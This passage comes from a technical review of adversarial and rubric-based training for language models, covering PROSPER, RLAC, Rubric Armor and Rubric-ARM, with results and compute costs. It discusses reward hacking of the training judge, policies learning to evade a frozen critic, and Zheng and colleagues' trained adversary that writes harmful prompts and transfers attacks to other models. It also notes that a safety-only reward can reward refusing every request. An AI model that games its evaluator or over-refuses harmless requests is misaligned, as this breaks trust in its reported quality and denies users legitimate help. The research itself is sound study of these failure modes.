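| 3B, PROSPER | 26.0 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 20.94 |

The AlpacaEval gains are the most convincing. PROSPER raised the larger model's win rate by 18.3 points and the smaller one's by 11.7, and about two thirds of each gain remains after correcting for length. The hyperparameter list gives a single random seed and the tables give no margins of error, so the variation between runs is unknown. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, sampling alone gives a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. Both gains are far larger than that, but a difference of a point or two could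 be due to chance.

The Arena-Hard gain is weaker evidence. Under style control, it shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.9 for the 7B model, so that gain may come mostly from GPT-5-mini favoring longer or more heavily formatted answers. For the 3B model, it hardly shrinks, from 5.4 to 5.0. The researchers also used Arena-Hard results to choose the share of pairs to keep. Because the best-scoring setting in such a comparison wins partly by luck, the score of 49.2 is probably a little too high. They don't report how many settings they tried. AlpacaEval had no stated role in the choice, and PROSPER gained more there, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

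The size of PROSPER's lead over RLCF depends on which version of RLCF is used. Zhang and colleagues describe their rebuilt version as comparable to the checkpoint that RLCF's developers released, which is true of three of the four scores. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, however, the rebuilt version scores 17.24 and the released checkpoint 28.08, so PROSPER leads them by 20.4 and 9.5 points respectively. The rebuilt version also scores below the untrained model on this measure but above it on AlpacaEval without length control, which suggests that it learned to write longer answers more than better ones. A 9.5-point lead is still large, but the released checkpoint was trained with DPO, so that comparison, unlike the one with the rebuilt version, does not hold the update rule constant.

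### Win rates under the training judge

In another test, the 7B policies answered 500 held-out prompts and Qwen3-14B compared their responses on every checklist item. A policy's win rate was the share of items it won, averaged over prompts. PROSPER's win rate was roughly three quarters against the untrained model and two thirds against RLCF.

PROSPER therefore produces responses that its judge prefers. But the same judge supplied the training signal, so this test can't detect reward hacking. A model trained with PROSPER would also have a higher win rate if it had learned to exploit a quirk of Qwen3-14B. The AlpacaEval results are some reassurance, since GPT-5-mini wasn't used in training.

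A larger limitation is that the win rate averages over criteria, whereas PROSPER's objective concerns the worst one. A policy that always won on three criteria and always lost on the fourth would also have a win rate of 75%. To test the objective directly, the researchers would have to report the lowest win rate across criteria for each prompt, or at least how often the trained policy lost badly on some criterion.

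### Separate criteria and an adaptive opponent

The researchers also trained two simplified versions of PROSPER, each without one of the three players. In PROSPER-JC (for "joint check"), the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall verdict on each pair, so the chooser has only one criterion to choose from. The comparison policy still adapts to the learner. In PROSPER-VB, the version with a fixed opponent, the judge still assesses each criterion separately and the chooser still picks the worst one.

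| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PROSPER-JC | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.21 |
| 7B, PROSPER-VB | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.64 |
| 7B, PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.61 |
| 3B, PROSPER-JC | 22.9 | 23.4 | 24.7 | 7.4 |
| 3B, PROSPER-VB | 25.1 | 23.6 | 34.8 | 19.99 |
| 3B, PROSPER | 26.0 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 20.94 |

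The adaptive opponent seems to help a little. PROSPER beats PROSPER-VB on all eight scores, by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The eight scores aren't independent, though, because they come from only two pairs of training runs, and four are corrected versions of the other four.

The results are less clear on whether judging criteria separately helps. With the 7B model, PROSPER-JC, which judges the checklist as a whole, does just as well as PROSPER on AlpacaEval and has the best length-controlled score by 0.6 points. It gets almost all of PROSPER's AlpacaEval gain over RLCF, so that gain can't depend on separate criteria or on choosing the worst one. The pairwise judge may account for much of it. On Arena-Hard, however, PROSPER is 5.0 points ahead of PROSPER-JC.

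With the 3B model, PROSPER-JC has a length-controlled score of 7.4, the lowest of any version and well below the untrained model's 12.79. There is no obvious reason why a joint verdict should rank last on this measure here but first with the other model size. A joint verdict might mislead a small policy more easily, or this run may have gone wrong.

PROSPER-JC also changes two things, since the judge no longer considers each criterion separately and the algorithm no longer picks the worst one. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version that compares responses one criterion at a time and then averages the results, which would have separated the two effects. Their experiments therefore can't show whether choosing the worst criterion is better than averaging all of them.

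The experiments didn't compare PROSPER with a trained adversary either. The PROSPER paper describes PROSPER-VB as similar to P3O, Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, but PROSPER-VB lacks P3O's trained preference model. It is still unknown whether a trained adversary would find weaknesses that PROSPER misses.

### Effects on other abilities

The researchers ran five more benchmarks to check that training hadn't damaged the models. For the 7B model, PROSPER changed the scores for general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and common sense (HellaSwag) by less than half a point each.

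The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 68.42 to 65.97. It fell about as much with the rebuilt RLCF and both simplified versions of PROSPER, and by two to three points with all four methods on the 3B model. The drop therefore seems to come from something the methods share, such as the training data or the update rule, rather than from the worst-case rule.

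IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. PROSPER lowered the 7B model's score from 71.16 to 69.50. That is a difference of nine of the 541 prompts, which could easily be chance. Still, training on checklists of instructions might be expected to raise the score. PROSPER-VB did raise it, to 73.75, while RLCF lowered it to 67.83.

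Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against an adversary didn't make the policy overly conservative. The benchmarks support a narrower conclusion, that the model kept its knowledge, because a policy could become more cautious or bland in conversation and still answer multiple-choice questions as well as before.

### Tests by an outside developer

The only outside evidence on PROSPER appears to come from two models by one developer, who publishes as "promotion" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and used PROSPER as a baseline for a rival method. The developer's tests are small but, unlike the original experiments, include separate results for each criterion.

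*Qwen3-8B-PROSPER-baseline* learned from a Qwen3-32B judge that compared responses on four criteria. The same judge then compared the trained model with its starting point on 100 held-out prompts. *Qwen3-8B-NBPO* reports the same test for the rival method, Nash Bargaining Preference Optimization. Nash bargaining maximises the product of the gains on all the criteria, so a gain near zero on any of them makes the product small.

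| Criterion | Win rate of PROSPER against the starting model | Win rate of NBPO against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.0% | 57.2% |
| Truthfulness | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| Honesty | 51.6% | 54.3% |
| Instruction following | 51.7% | 53.1% |

PROSPER's reported failure on truthfulness is a shortfall of 0.2 percentage points, which on 100 prompts is indistinguishable from a tie. NBPO's lead on all four criteria is stronger evidence, but the comparison may not have been fair. NBPO's step size and training budget were chosen using its own objective, and it is unclear whether PROSPER was tuned similarly. Another method in the same release, tested in *Qwen3 8B HTMNPO helpfulness*, stayed within 0.2 points of 50% on every criterion, so some of these runs barely changed the model.

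NBPO didn't protect every criterion in a stricter test. *NBPO HelpSteer2 four-objective panel* trained a Llama model with NBPO and tested it with two judges that had not supplied the training preferences. The model won 58.2% of comparisons with its starting model on average, but only 47.1% on its worst criterion. PROSPER has no published result from outside judges that reports each criterion separately.

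Training had a large effect on the second PROSPER model, *Llama-3.1-8B-TLDR-PROSPER*, which writes summaries. Against its starting model, it won 91.0% of comparisons on coverage, 85.0% on helpfulness and 56.2% on faithfulness, but only 36.3% on conciseness. The starting model would score 50% against itself on each criterion, so training lowered the worst win rate by almost 14 points.

PROSPER's worst-case rule should have resisted this by selecting conciseness as the criterion to improve once the summaries began to lose on it. It may have failed to do so because all the methods in this test learned from one shared pool of responses. If the developer generated that pool before training, PROSPER's estimates described the starting model throughout, so the algorithm could not detect that the summaries were becoming less concise. In the original experiments, the policy generated new responses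 for the second epoch, which gave the algorithm one chance to correct such a drift.

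## How does training against a second model work, and what has it achieved?

RLAC is meant for tasks whose criteria nobody can list in full. It trains a critic to predict which criterion a response fails, whereas PROSPER compares every criterion.

### From "all criteria met" to a game

*RLAC* starts from a strict definition of success, under which a response is correct only if it meets every criterion. Let R(y, c) be 1 if response y meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. For one prompt, the generator π should maximise

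average over y from π of [ R(y, c₁) × R(y, c₂) × … ],

which is the probability of writing a fully correct response. A product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1, so it always equals its smallest factor. The goal is therefore the same as maximising

average over y from π of [ min over c of R(y, c) ].

This doesn't make the problem easier yet, because finding the minimum still means checking every criterion. The next step gives the search to the critic, which reads the prompt and the response and writes down one criterion. If κ(c | y) is the probability that the critic names c after reading y, the game is

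max over π of min over κ of [ average of R(y, c) over y from π and c from κ(· | y) ].

A perfect critic would name a failed criterion whenever there was one, so the generator's average reward would equal its probability of being fully correct. A real critic misses some failures, which makes the reward too high. Suppose a biography contains 30 facts and five are wrong. A critic that picked facts at random would find an error one time in six, so the biography would pass 83% of the time. This pass rate equals the share of facts that are correct, which is the equally weighted average over all the criteria. As the critic gets better at finding errors, the reward moves from this average towards an all-or-nothing score.

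It helps that the critic is fallible, because a response with two errors still passes more often than one with ten. In the medical experiments with a single all-or-nothing criterion, by contrast, all eight responses to a prompt often got the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from.

### The worst criterion for a response or for a prompt

PROSPER also trains on the worst criterion, but it takes the average at a different point. Zhang and colleagues average over the policy's responses to a prompt and then pick the criterion with the worst result. RLAC's critic picks a criterion for each response separately. The difference is easiest to see with pass-or-fail criteria and without PROSPER's comparison policy:

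| Responses to one prompt | Worst criterion for each response, then average | Average for each criterion, then worst |
|---|---|---|
| Half meet only criterion 1, half meet only criterion 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Half meet both, half meet neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All meet only criterion 1 | 0 | 0 |

Users see one response each time they ask a question. A policy that meets only criterion 1 half the time and only criterion 2 the other half never gives them a fully correct answer. RLAC's measure reflects this, while PROSPER's measure gives the policy the same score as one that meets both criteria half the time. However, RLAC's measure also gives it no higher a score than a policy that never meets criterion 2, even though the first policy has learned to meet each criterion separately.

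For example, if the mushroom answers are judged on "gives factual detail" and "is funny", the factual answer and the funny one each fail one criterion. A perfect critic would give both a reward of 0, so RLAC would not favour either, while PROSPER would move towards an even mixture. RLAC could improve the generator only once it happened to write an answer that was both detailed and funny.

RLAC also has no comparison policy. Its reward depends on whether a single response meets a criterion, so it needs criteria that an outside check can verify. PROSPER's pairwise judge could use a criterion such as "funnier than the alternative", but RLAC could not.

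### One round of training

Each round has these steps:

1. For each prompt, the generator writes several responses, ten for a biography or eight for a program.
2. The critic reads each response and names criteria that it probably fails, four for a biography or two for a program.
3. The validator checks whether the response meets them.
4. The generator trains with DPO on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that passed and one that failed.
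5. The critic trains with DPO on pairs of criteria for the same response. The chosen criterion is one that the response really fails, and the rejected one is either met or invalid.

If the response fails the named criterion, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the response meets it, the rewards are reversed. Invalid proposals count against the critic, which would otherwise learn to earn rewards by inventing faults. The algorithm resets both reference policies in every round, so DPO limits how far each model moves in one round but not over the whole run.

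In the paper's pseudocode, the generator's reward for each response is based on one criterion. In the paper's discussion of the settings, however, a response succeeds only if it passes all the critic's checks. More checks per response therefore make success rarer and use more resources.

DPO needs both a passing and a failing response to the same prompt, so the generator can't learn from a prompt if all its responses pass or all fail. If each of ten responses independently passed 90% of the time, all ten would pass for about a third of prompts. A critic that continues to find faults therefore leaves more prompts usable for training.

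For biographies, the critic gives a reason, a sentence number and the disputed claim in at most eight words. The validator confirms that the sentence makes this claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia. In one biography, the generator wrote that the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic disputed the opening description of her as a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it disputed the claim about the prayer, which took place in a church hall in New York rather than a mosque.

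For programs, the critic writes an input meant to cause an error. The validator runs the generator's program and a reference solution on this input and compares the outputs. In one task, the generator had to write a function that could resize a drawing, but its version erased the drawing. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, where there was nothing to erase. The trained critic used a canvas with filled pixels, which exposes the bug.

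### Results on biographies and programs

The biography experiments used 120 people for training and 50 others for testing. FactScore is the share of facts in a biography that are correct according to Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B and biographies of eight sentences, the results were:

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 |
| ArmoRM (a reward model scores the whole text) | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 |
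| FactTune-FS (checks every fact) | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 |

RLAC had the highest score and used less than a fifth as many checks as FactTune-FS, but its lead over FactTune-FS was small, at 0.022 with the larger model. RLAC's biographies contained on average 0.8 fewer errors but also 0.8 fewer correct facts. When the researchers repeated the eight-sentence experiment three times with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016 between runs. If scores vary as much with the larger model, RLAC's lead there could be chance. But RLAC was also ahead with both models on four-sentence biographies, and on texts about medical conditions (0.955 against 0.945), so it seems to be at least as accurate as checking everything.

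RLAC's much larger lead over the policy trained with the ArmoRM reward model is less surprising. Unlike that policy, RLAC and FactTune-FS were trained with FactScore's fact checker as the validator, and the same checker later scored their outputs.

Checking a few facts can match checking all of them. One reason *RLAC* gives is that splitting a text into separate facts produces near-duplicates, so exhaustive checking counts what is essentially one claim many times. For example, a single sentence about Aaron Kwok, a singer and actor from Hong Kong, can yield "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer", "is a renowned Hong Kong singer" and several more.

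RLAC's stated goal is a response without any errors, but FactScore is an average. The trained model still made about three errors per biography, so it probably wrote few without any. The results don't include the share of error-free biographies.

Training against an unskilled critic can also make the model worse at first. In the early rounds with Qwen3-8B, FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 because the critic often disputed minor points or correct facts. The score rose once the critic had improved.

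For programs, RLAC trained on 2,000 problems from a set of about 22,000. The researchers compared it with two methods that used the whole set, one with rewards from a reward model and one with rewards from running the tests supplied with each problem. These are the average scores on nine benchmark measures:

| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | Supplied tests | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
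| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

RLAC's leads of 0.9 and 0.7 points over the supplied tests are modest. It ranked first outright on 12 of the 18 individual scores. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, its gain with the Instruct model was three problems (153 solved instead of 150). More notably, RLAC kept up with the other methods while training on less than a tenth of the problems.

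### What happens when the critic stays frozen

Training a critic is worthwhile only if an untrained one would do worse. The researchers tested this by freezing the critic and training the generator alone. For eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-4B, the outcome was mixed:

| Critic | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
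| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Training the critic did not improve FactScore. The generator scored 0.008 higher with the frozen critic, but that is only half the standard deviation between runs, so the two are effectively tied, and an untrained critic was enough for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The biographies do differ in how much information they contain. The generator wrote more correct facts than it had before training when the critic was trained too, but fewer when the critic was frozen. The trained critic led to 3.8 more correct facts per biography than the frozen one, and 1.1 more errors. Which result is better depends on how much worse a false statement is than a missing one.

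The researchers conclude that the generator had learned to evade the frozen critic. Before long, about 81% of the claims that critic disputed were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic late in training. The generator facing the trained critic earned less reward than the one facing the frozen critic, although its biographies were about as accurate and more informative, so the generator's reward is a poor measure of progress in adversarial training.

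Evasion doesn't fully explain the missing facts, though. RLAC gives no reward for including more facts, whether or not the critic adapts, so the generator could reduce its risk by writing less in both cases. It isn't clear why the generator wrote less only with the frozen critic.

In the programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The share could fall because a better generator leaves fewer bugs to find, but the generator facing the frozen critic hardly improved (from 91.5% to 92.1% on HumanEval), so evasion is the more likely explanation. The frozen critic's tests had also become minor variations on earlier ones. With the trained critic, the generator reached 93.3%, which is only two more problems solved than with the frozen one. The experiment therefore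 gives stronger evidence that a generator can evade a frozen critic than that evasion does much damage.

Other methods keep changing the training target without using an opponent. *Rubric Curriculum RL* trains one model and changes which criteria it works on over time. In the paper's experiments, this method was still improving after 1,000 steps, while the comparison methods stopped improving within a few hundred.

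*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer prompts and to write new criteria after reading several of its own answers. A frozen copy of the starting model discards invalid criteria, and another frozen model grades the answers. The model in training earns rewards for criteria that distinguish between its current answers and agree with other rubrics it has proposed. It gains nothing by making every answer fail, so the criterion writer isn't an adversary. With Qwen3-8B, EvoRubric averaged 56.3 on five benchmarks, against 53.2 when a separate, untrained model updated the rubric. Removing the training signal for writing criteria lowered scores on the two medical benchmarks by 3.6 and 3.8 points. Learning to write criteria can therefore help even when the same model writes the answers.

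### An adversary that writes prompts

A policy can also have weaknesses that its training prompts never reveal. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained an adversary μ to write prompts that a defender π answers badly. Their objective is

max over π of min over μ of [ average of r(x, y) − D(x) ],

where the adversary writes the prompt x, the defender writes the response y, and r scores the response. In their experiments, r was the probability that a classifier considered the response safe. D(x) is a bonus for diversity. It is higher when a prompt shares few phrases with earlier prompts and differs from them in meaning. Without it, the adversary's best strategy would be to repeat the one prompt that the defender handles worst. The two models took turns, with 200 training steps for the defender and then 400 for the adversary.

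The researchers tested the defender on four sets of harmful prompts and measured how often it gave an unsafe response:

| Training of the defender | Anthropic red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| Adversary without the diversity bonus | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
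| Adversary with the diversity bonus | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

Training against an adversary without the bonus was barely better than training on a fixed set of prompts. Adding the bonus reduced unsafe responses by roughly 40% to 60% compared with fixed prompts. The defender learns little else from an adversary that keeps exploiting the same weakness. RLAC has no such bonus, perhaps because its critic must find a fault in a particular response and can't simply reuse an old one.

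The adversary also improved. Zheng and colleagues used its rewrites of the Anthropic prompts to attack three other models. These attacks succeeded 48.6% of the time, compared with 37.7% for an attacker trained without an improving opponent.

The reward in these experiments measured only safety, so a defender that refused every request would have scored perfectly. The figures can't show whether the defender became less willing to answer harmless questions. Training on several criteria would also require a rule for combining them into one response score, because finding harder prompts doesn't determine how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

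### An adversary that attacks the rubric

RLAC's critic looks for a criterion that a given response fails. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the search and looks for a bad response that passes every criterion in a given rubric. Such a response reveals a gap that a policy could exploit. For example, if a user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

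Their method, RubricArmor, closes such gaps before training starts. A language model writes a first rubric for the prompt, and then attacks and repairs alternate:

1. An attacker writes a response that should pass the rubric and describes what is wrong with it.
2. A verifier grades the response. The attack continues only if the response meets every criterion.
3. A quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
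4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The method accepts the revision if the bad response no longer gets full marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. RubricArmor fills all these roles by prompting existing models, so it uses an adversary but trains only the policy.

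Yang and colleagues measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two responses the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, with the average number of criteria rising from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests.

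The attack needed both a written response and a deliberate flaw in it. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that passed the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. A concrete bad answer seems to prevent the repair model from adding requirements that sound sensible but penalise good responses.

The repaired rubrics also led to better policies. The researchers trained three models with GRPO on 2,000 prompts and evaluated each on five scores. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons and lost the other two by less than half a point. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on the original rubrics and 33.6% after training on the repaired ones.

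RubricArmor can't change the rubric once training is under way, even if the policy discovers a trick that the attacker never tried. It also doesn't address the problem of compensation between criteria, because the reward is still the share of criteria met. For example, the seitan answer fails the allergy criterion, so it doesn't count as a successful attack, but it would still outscore "Try mushrooms."

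### Two trained models on the same side

Two models can be trained together without competing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes a rubric for a prompt and another uses it to judge which of two responses is better. Both models get a reward of 1 if the judge picks the response labeled as preferred in the dataset, and 0 otherwise. The judge gets a further reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.

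A better critic lowers the generator's reward in RLAC, whereas a better judge raises the rubric writer's reward in Rubric-ARM, because good rubrics then lead to correct verdicts more often. The labels in Rubric-ARM stay fixed, so the rubric writer and judge can't increase their reward merely by agreeing with each other.

Even when the two models cooperate, each one's training target shifts as the other changes, so Xu, Liu and colleagues train one model at a time. They first train the judge, using a stored rubric for each example, then freeze it and train the rubric writer. They argue that the writer's training signal is noisier because it depends both on which rubric the writer tries and on whether the judge applies it correctly, so a more reliable judge makes the signal clearer. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on ten judging tests from 74.8% to 72.4%. An earlier system, which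 trained the two parts separately by imitation, scored 70.1%.

The policy that will answer users is a third model, which trains afterwards on the judge's verdicts. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 36.2% to 42.5% after one round of DPO and to 44.0% with repeated rounds. Repeated DPO with RLCF, the checklist method, reached 39.2%.

Two models that learn together may also come to depend on each other. Yang and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM's rubric writer with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader instead of its own judge. Its rubrics were right 68.5% of the time, slightly less often than unrepaired rubrics from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the training data and the test domains, but the loss of its usual judge and the rubric writer's small size (8 billion parameters) are also possible reasons.

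A critic can also cooperate with the policy. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic comments on a response and another model revises it. In one version, the critic's reward is 1 if the revision is better than the original, 0.5 if it is about as good and 0 if it is worse. In another version, the reward also depends on whether the comment identified a real weakness and whether the revision dealt with it. A critic that points out an error the other model can't fix earns little under either version, but would earn the full reward in RLAC.

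## How many samples and judge calls does each approach need?

RLAC uses a critic to reduce the number of checks, since the validator tests only the criteria that the critic names. The size of the reduction depends on how many checks the alternatives make. For one prompt, they make a number of checks that depends mainly on the number of responses n, the number of criteria K, and the number of times the judge repeats each judgment.

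### Counting calls for one prompt

A pointwise judge that scores each criterion separately makes n × K calls per prompt, where n is the number of responses and K is the number of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt and use 7 to 20 criteria, which comes to 112 to 320 calls. When their judge rates each response against the whole rubric at once, it makes only 16 calls. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) puts up to four criteria in each request, so a five-item rubric takes two requests per response.

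The number of times the judge repeats each score can matter more than the number of responses or criteria. RLCF, the checklist method, samples two responses, but its judge scores each response 25 times on every checklist item, so a five-item checklist takes 250 scores. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* identifies the judge as the computational bottleneck for this reason.

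In self-play, the judge compares each of n responses with each of B responses sampled from the opponent, which takes n × B comparisons. Wu and colleagues derive this count for the full version of SPPO, which would use the B extra responses to estimate the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Their practical version replaces this constant with a fixed number and compares the n responses with each other, so five responses form ten distinct pairs. The length of the rubric doesn't change the number of comparisons because the judge gives one overall verdict per pair.

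Estimating each win rate from two responses instead of five hardly changed SPPO's final AlpacaEval win rate (28.3% against 28.5%). This shows that the update tolerates a noisy win rate. It doesn't show that SPPO would work with fewer judge calls, because the procedure still generated five responses and used all their comparisons to pick the best and the worst.

The number of judge calls needed to compare all pairs of responses grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses three simpler schemes as baselines. With 16 responses and five criteria, giving each response one overall score takes 16 calls, scoring each response on every criterion takes 80, and computing each response's win rate over all pairs takes 120. In general, with n responses and K criteria, comparing all pairs takes more calls than scoring every criterion once n exceeds 2K + 1.

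*ArenaRL* (2026) calls comparing all pairs "intractable for online training" and runs a knockout tournament instead. A plain knockout among 16 responses takes 15 matches, but it works poorly when preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the response that sits out the first match always wins. *ArenaRL* found that the results of ordinary tournaments depend heavily on the initial pairings, and its version seeds the responses first.

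To find the worst criterion, PROSPER compares each of M current responses with each of M reference responses, which takes M² comparisons per criterion. Estimating the gradient for two further responses takes another 2M comparisons per criterion. Judging all of these on all K criteria takes K(M² + 2M) comparisons. But PROSPER uses the last 2M only for the criterion it selects, so making those comparisons after the selection reduces the total to KM² + 2M.

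With Zhang and colleagues' settings (M = 2 and four responses in the regression), each criterion needs 12 comparisons, so a five-item checklist needs 60. At ten judgments per comparison, each prompt needs 600 judgments. Judging in two stages would take 280.

RLAC needs one validator call per response with a frozen critic. If the critic is also trained, it generates N criteria for each response, so the validator makes n × N calls for n responses. The pseudocode in *RLAC* samples these N criteria in addition to the one that decides the generator's reward, but the reported totals suggest that both models learned from the same checks. With 120 people, ten biographies per person and four criteria per biography, a round takes 4,800 checks, and the reported total of 76,800 equals 16 rounds.

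The table assumes six responses per prompt, which is what PROSPER's algorithm generates when M = 2, and counts each judgment once:

| Scheme | Calls per prompt | 5 criteria | 30 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, whole rubric at once | n | 6 | 6 |
| Pointwise, each criterion separately | nK | 30 | 180 |
| Self-play, one overall verdict on every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 15 | 15 |
| PROSPER, all comparisons on every criterion | K(M² + 2M) | 40 | 240 |
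| PROSPER, judged in two stages | KM² + 2M | 24 | 124 |
| RLAC, frozen critic | n | 6 | 6 |
| RLAC, trained critic with N = 4 | nN | 24 | 24 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. With five criteria, the choice of scheme affects the number of calls less than repeating each judgment 10 or 25 times does. When the number of criteria rises from five to 30, RLAC makes the same number of calls, while the counts for PROSPER and separate pointwise scoring grow about fivefold or sixfold.

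The number of comparisons PROSPER needs also rises steeply with M. More samples would help it detect rare responses and choose the right criterion, but with M = 8 and five criteria it would need 400 comparisons, or 336 if they were made in two stages. A pointwise judge could score the same 18 responses on all five criteria with 90 calls.

### Where PROSPER's computing time goes

For each model and epoch, Zhang and colleagues report about 2 hours of sampling and 50 hours of judging on 16 H100 GPUs, followed by 3 hours of training on 8. In GPU-hours:

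| Phase | GPU-hours per epoch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling responses | 32 | 4% |
| Judging | 800 | 93% |
| Training the policy | 24 | 3% |

Two epochs took about 1,700 GPU-hours per model, nearly all of it spent on judging. At 600 judgments per prompt, one pass over the dataset's 130,000 prompts would take 78 million judgments.

PROSPER avoids training a second model, but in this setup that saves little computing time. An adversary of the same size, trained on a similar amount of data, would add roughly 24 GPU-hours per epoch for updates and perhaps as many again for generating outputs. Memory and stability are stronger reasons to train a single policy. Making fewer judgments would save far more computing time. If the researchers judged every comparison on every criterion, switching to two stages would have roughly halved the total computing time.

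The number of judgments is only a rough guide to compute, because judges differ in size. RLCF collects 250 scores per prompt once, from a model with 72 billion parameters. PROSPER uses a judge with 14 billion parameters, which makes 1,200 judgments per prompt over two epochs. Multiplying the number of judgments by the judge's size in billions of parameters gives similar totals, 18,000 for RLCF and 16,800 for PROSPER. PROSPER's judge also reads two responses and writes a short explanation each time, so it probably uses more compute per judgment than this comparison implies.

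A judge can be much smaller than either of these. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts to a 1.7-billion-parameter probe judge. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, so it doesn't generate text. The larger judge took 10.7 times as long, and the policy trained with it got a lower rubric score (0.594 against 0.643).

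### What RLAC's savings include

For eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B, RLAC made about 77,000 validator calls. FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, made 439,000, or 5.7 times as many. Per biography, FactTune-FS makes about 7.5 times as many calls, since a biography of this length contains about 30 facts and RLAC checks four claims. The overall ratio is lower because RLAC trains for longer. Its total corresponds to 16 rounds, compared with about 12 for FactTune-FS.

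The saving grows with the length of the list:

| Task | Facts per text | Calls, FactTune-FS | Calls, RLAC | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-sentence biographies, Qwen3-8B | about 17 | 168,735 | 38,400 | 4.4-fold |
| Eight-sentence biographies, Qwen3-8B | about 30 | 438,949 | 76,800 | 5.7-fold |
| Medical conditions, Qwen3-4B | about 37 | 524,329 | 76,800 | 6.8-fold |

These totals depend on when training stops. In three runs on eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged about 71,000 calls, with a standard deviation of 20,000. It is fairer to compare how many calls each method needs to reach the same quality. To reach a FactScore of 0.84 with Qwen3-8B, RLAC needed about 67,000 calls and FactTune-FS needed 368,000, which is still 5.5 times as many.

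For programs, the total saving is much larger but matters less. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, against 7.86 million for the method that used the supplied tests, a 41-fold difference. But RLAC trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, which accounts for a factor of 11. Per problem, it ran 96 tests instead of about 357, a saving of less than fourfold. *RLAC* says that tests take little compute and gives the counts only for completeness.

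The counts also leave out the computation and memory the critic needs. For every validator call, the critic, a language model as large as the generator, has to read the response and write a criterion, so the 77,000 checks on biographies required 77,000 critic outputs. Developers also have to train the critic and store both it and its frozen reference. With programs, writing a test takes far more computation than running one, so RLAC may well have used more computation on each problem than the method that ran the supplied tests.

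One call can also involve more than one operation, such as the two-step check of a biography or the two program runs for each test. Another model also had to write the reference solutions beforehand. FactTune-FS, the alternative, also requires computation that isn't included in the call count, since it uses a language model to split every biography into facts. *RLAC* doesn't report computing times, so it is unclear how much the 5.7-fold reduction in calls reduces computation.

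### How many comparisons are enough?

The counts so far describe what each method uses, not what it would need to find the best policy. Bhatia and colleagues answer this second question for a simpler problem, in which there is a fixed list of d options, such as five driving policies. To find a mixture whose worst-case distance from the target set is within ε of the best possible, one needs about

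d²K / ε²

comparisons, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor.

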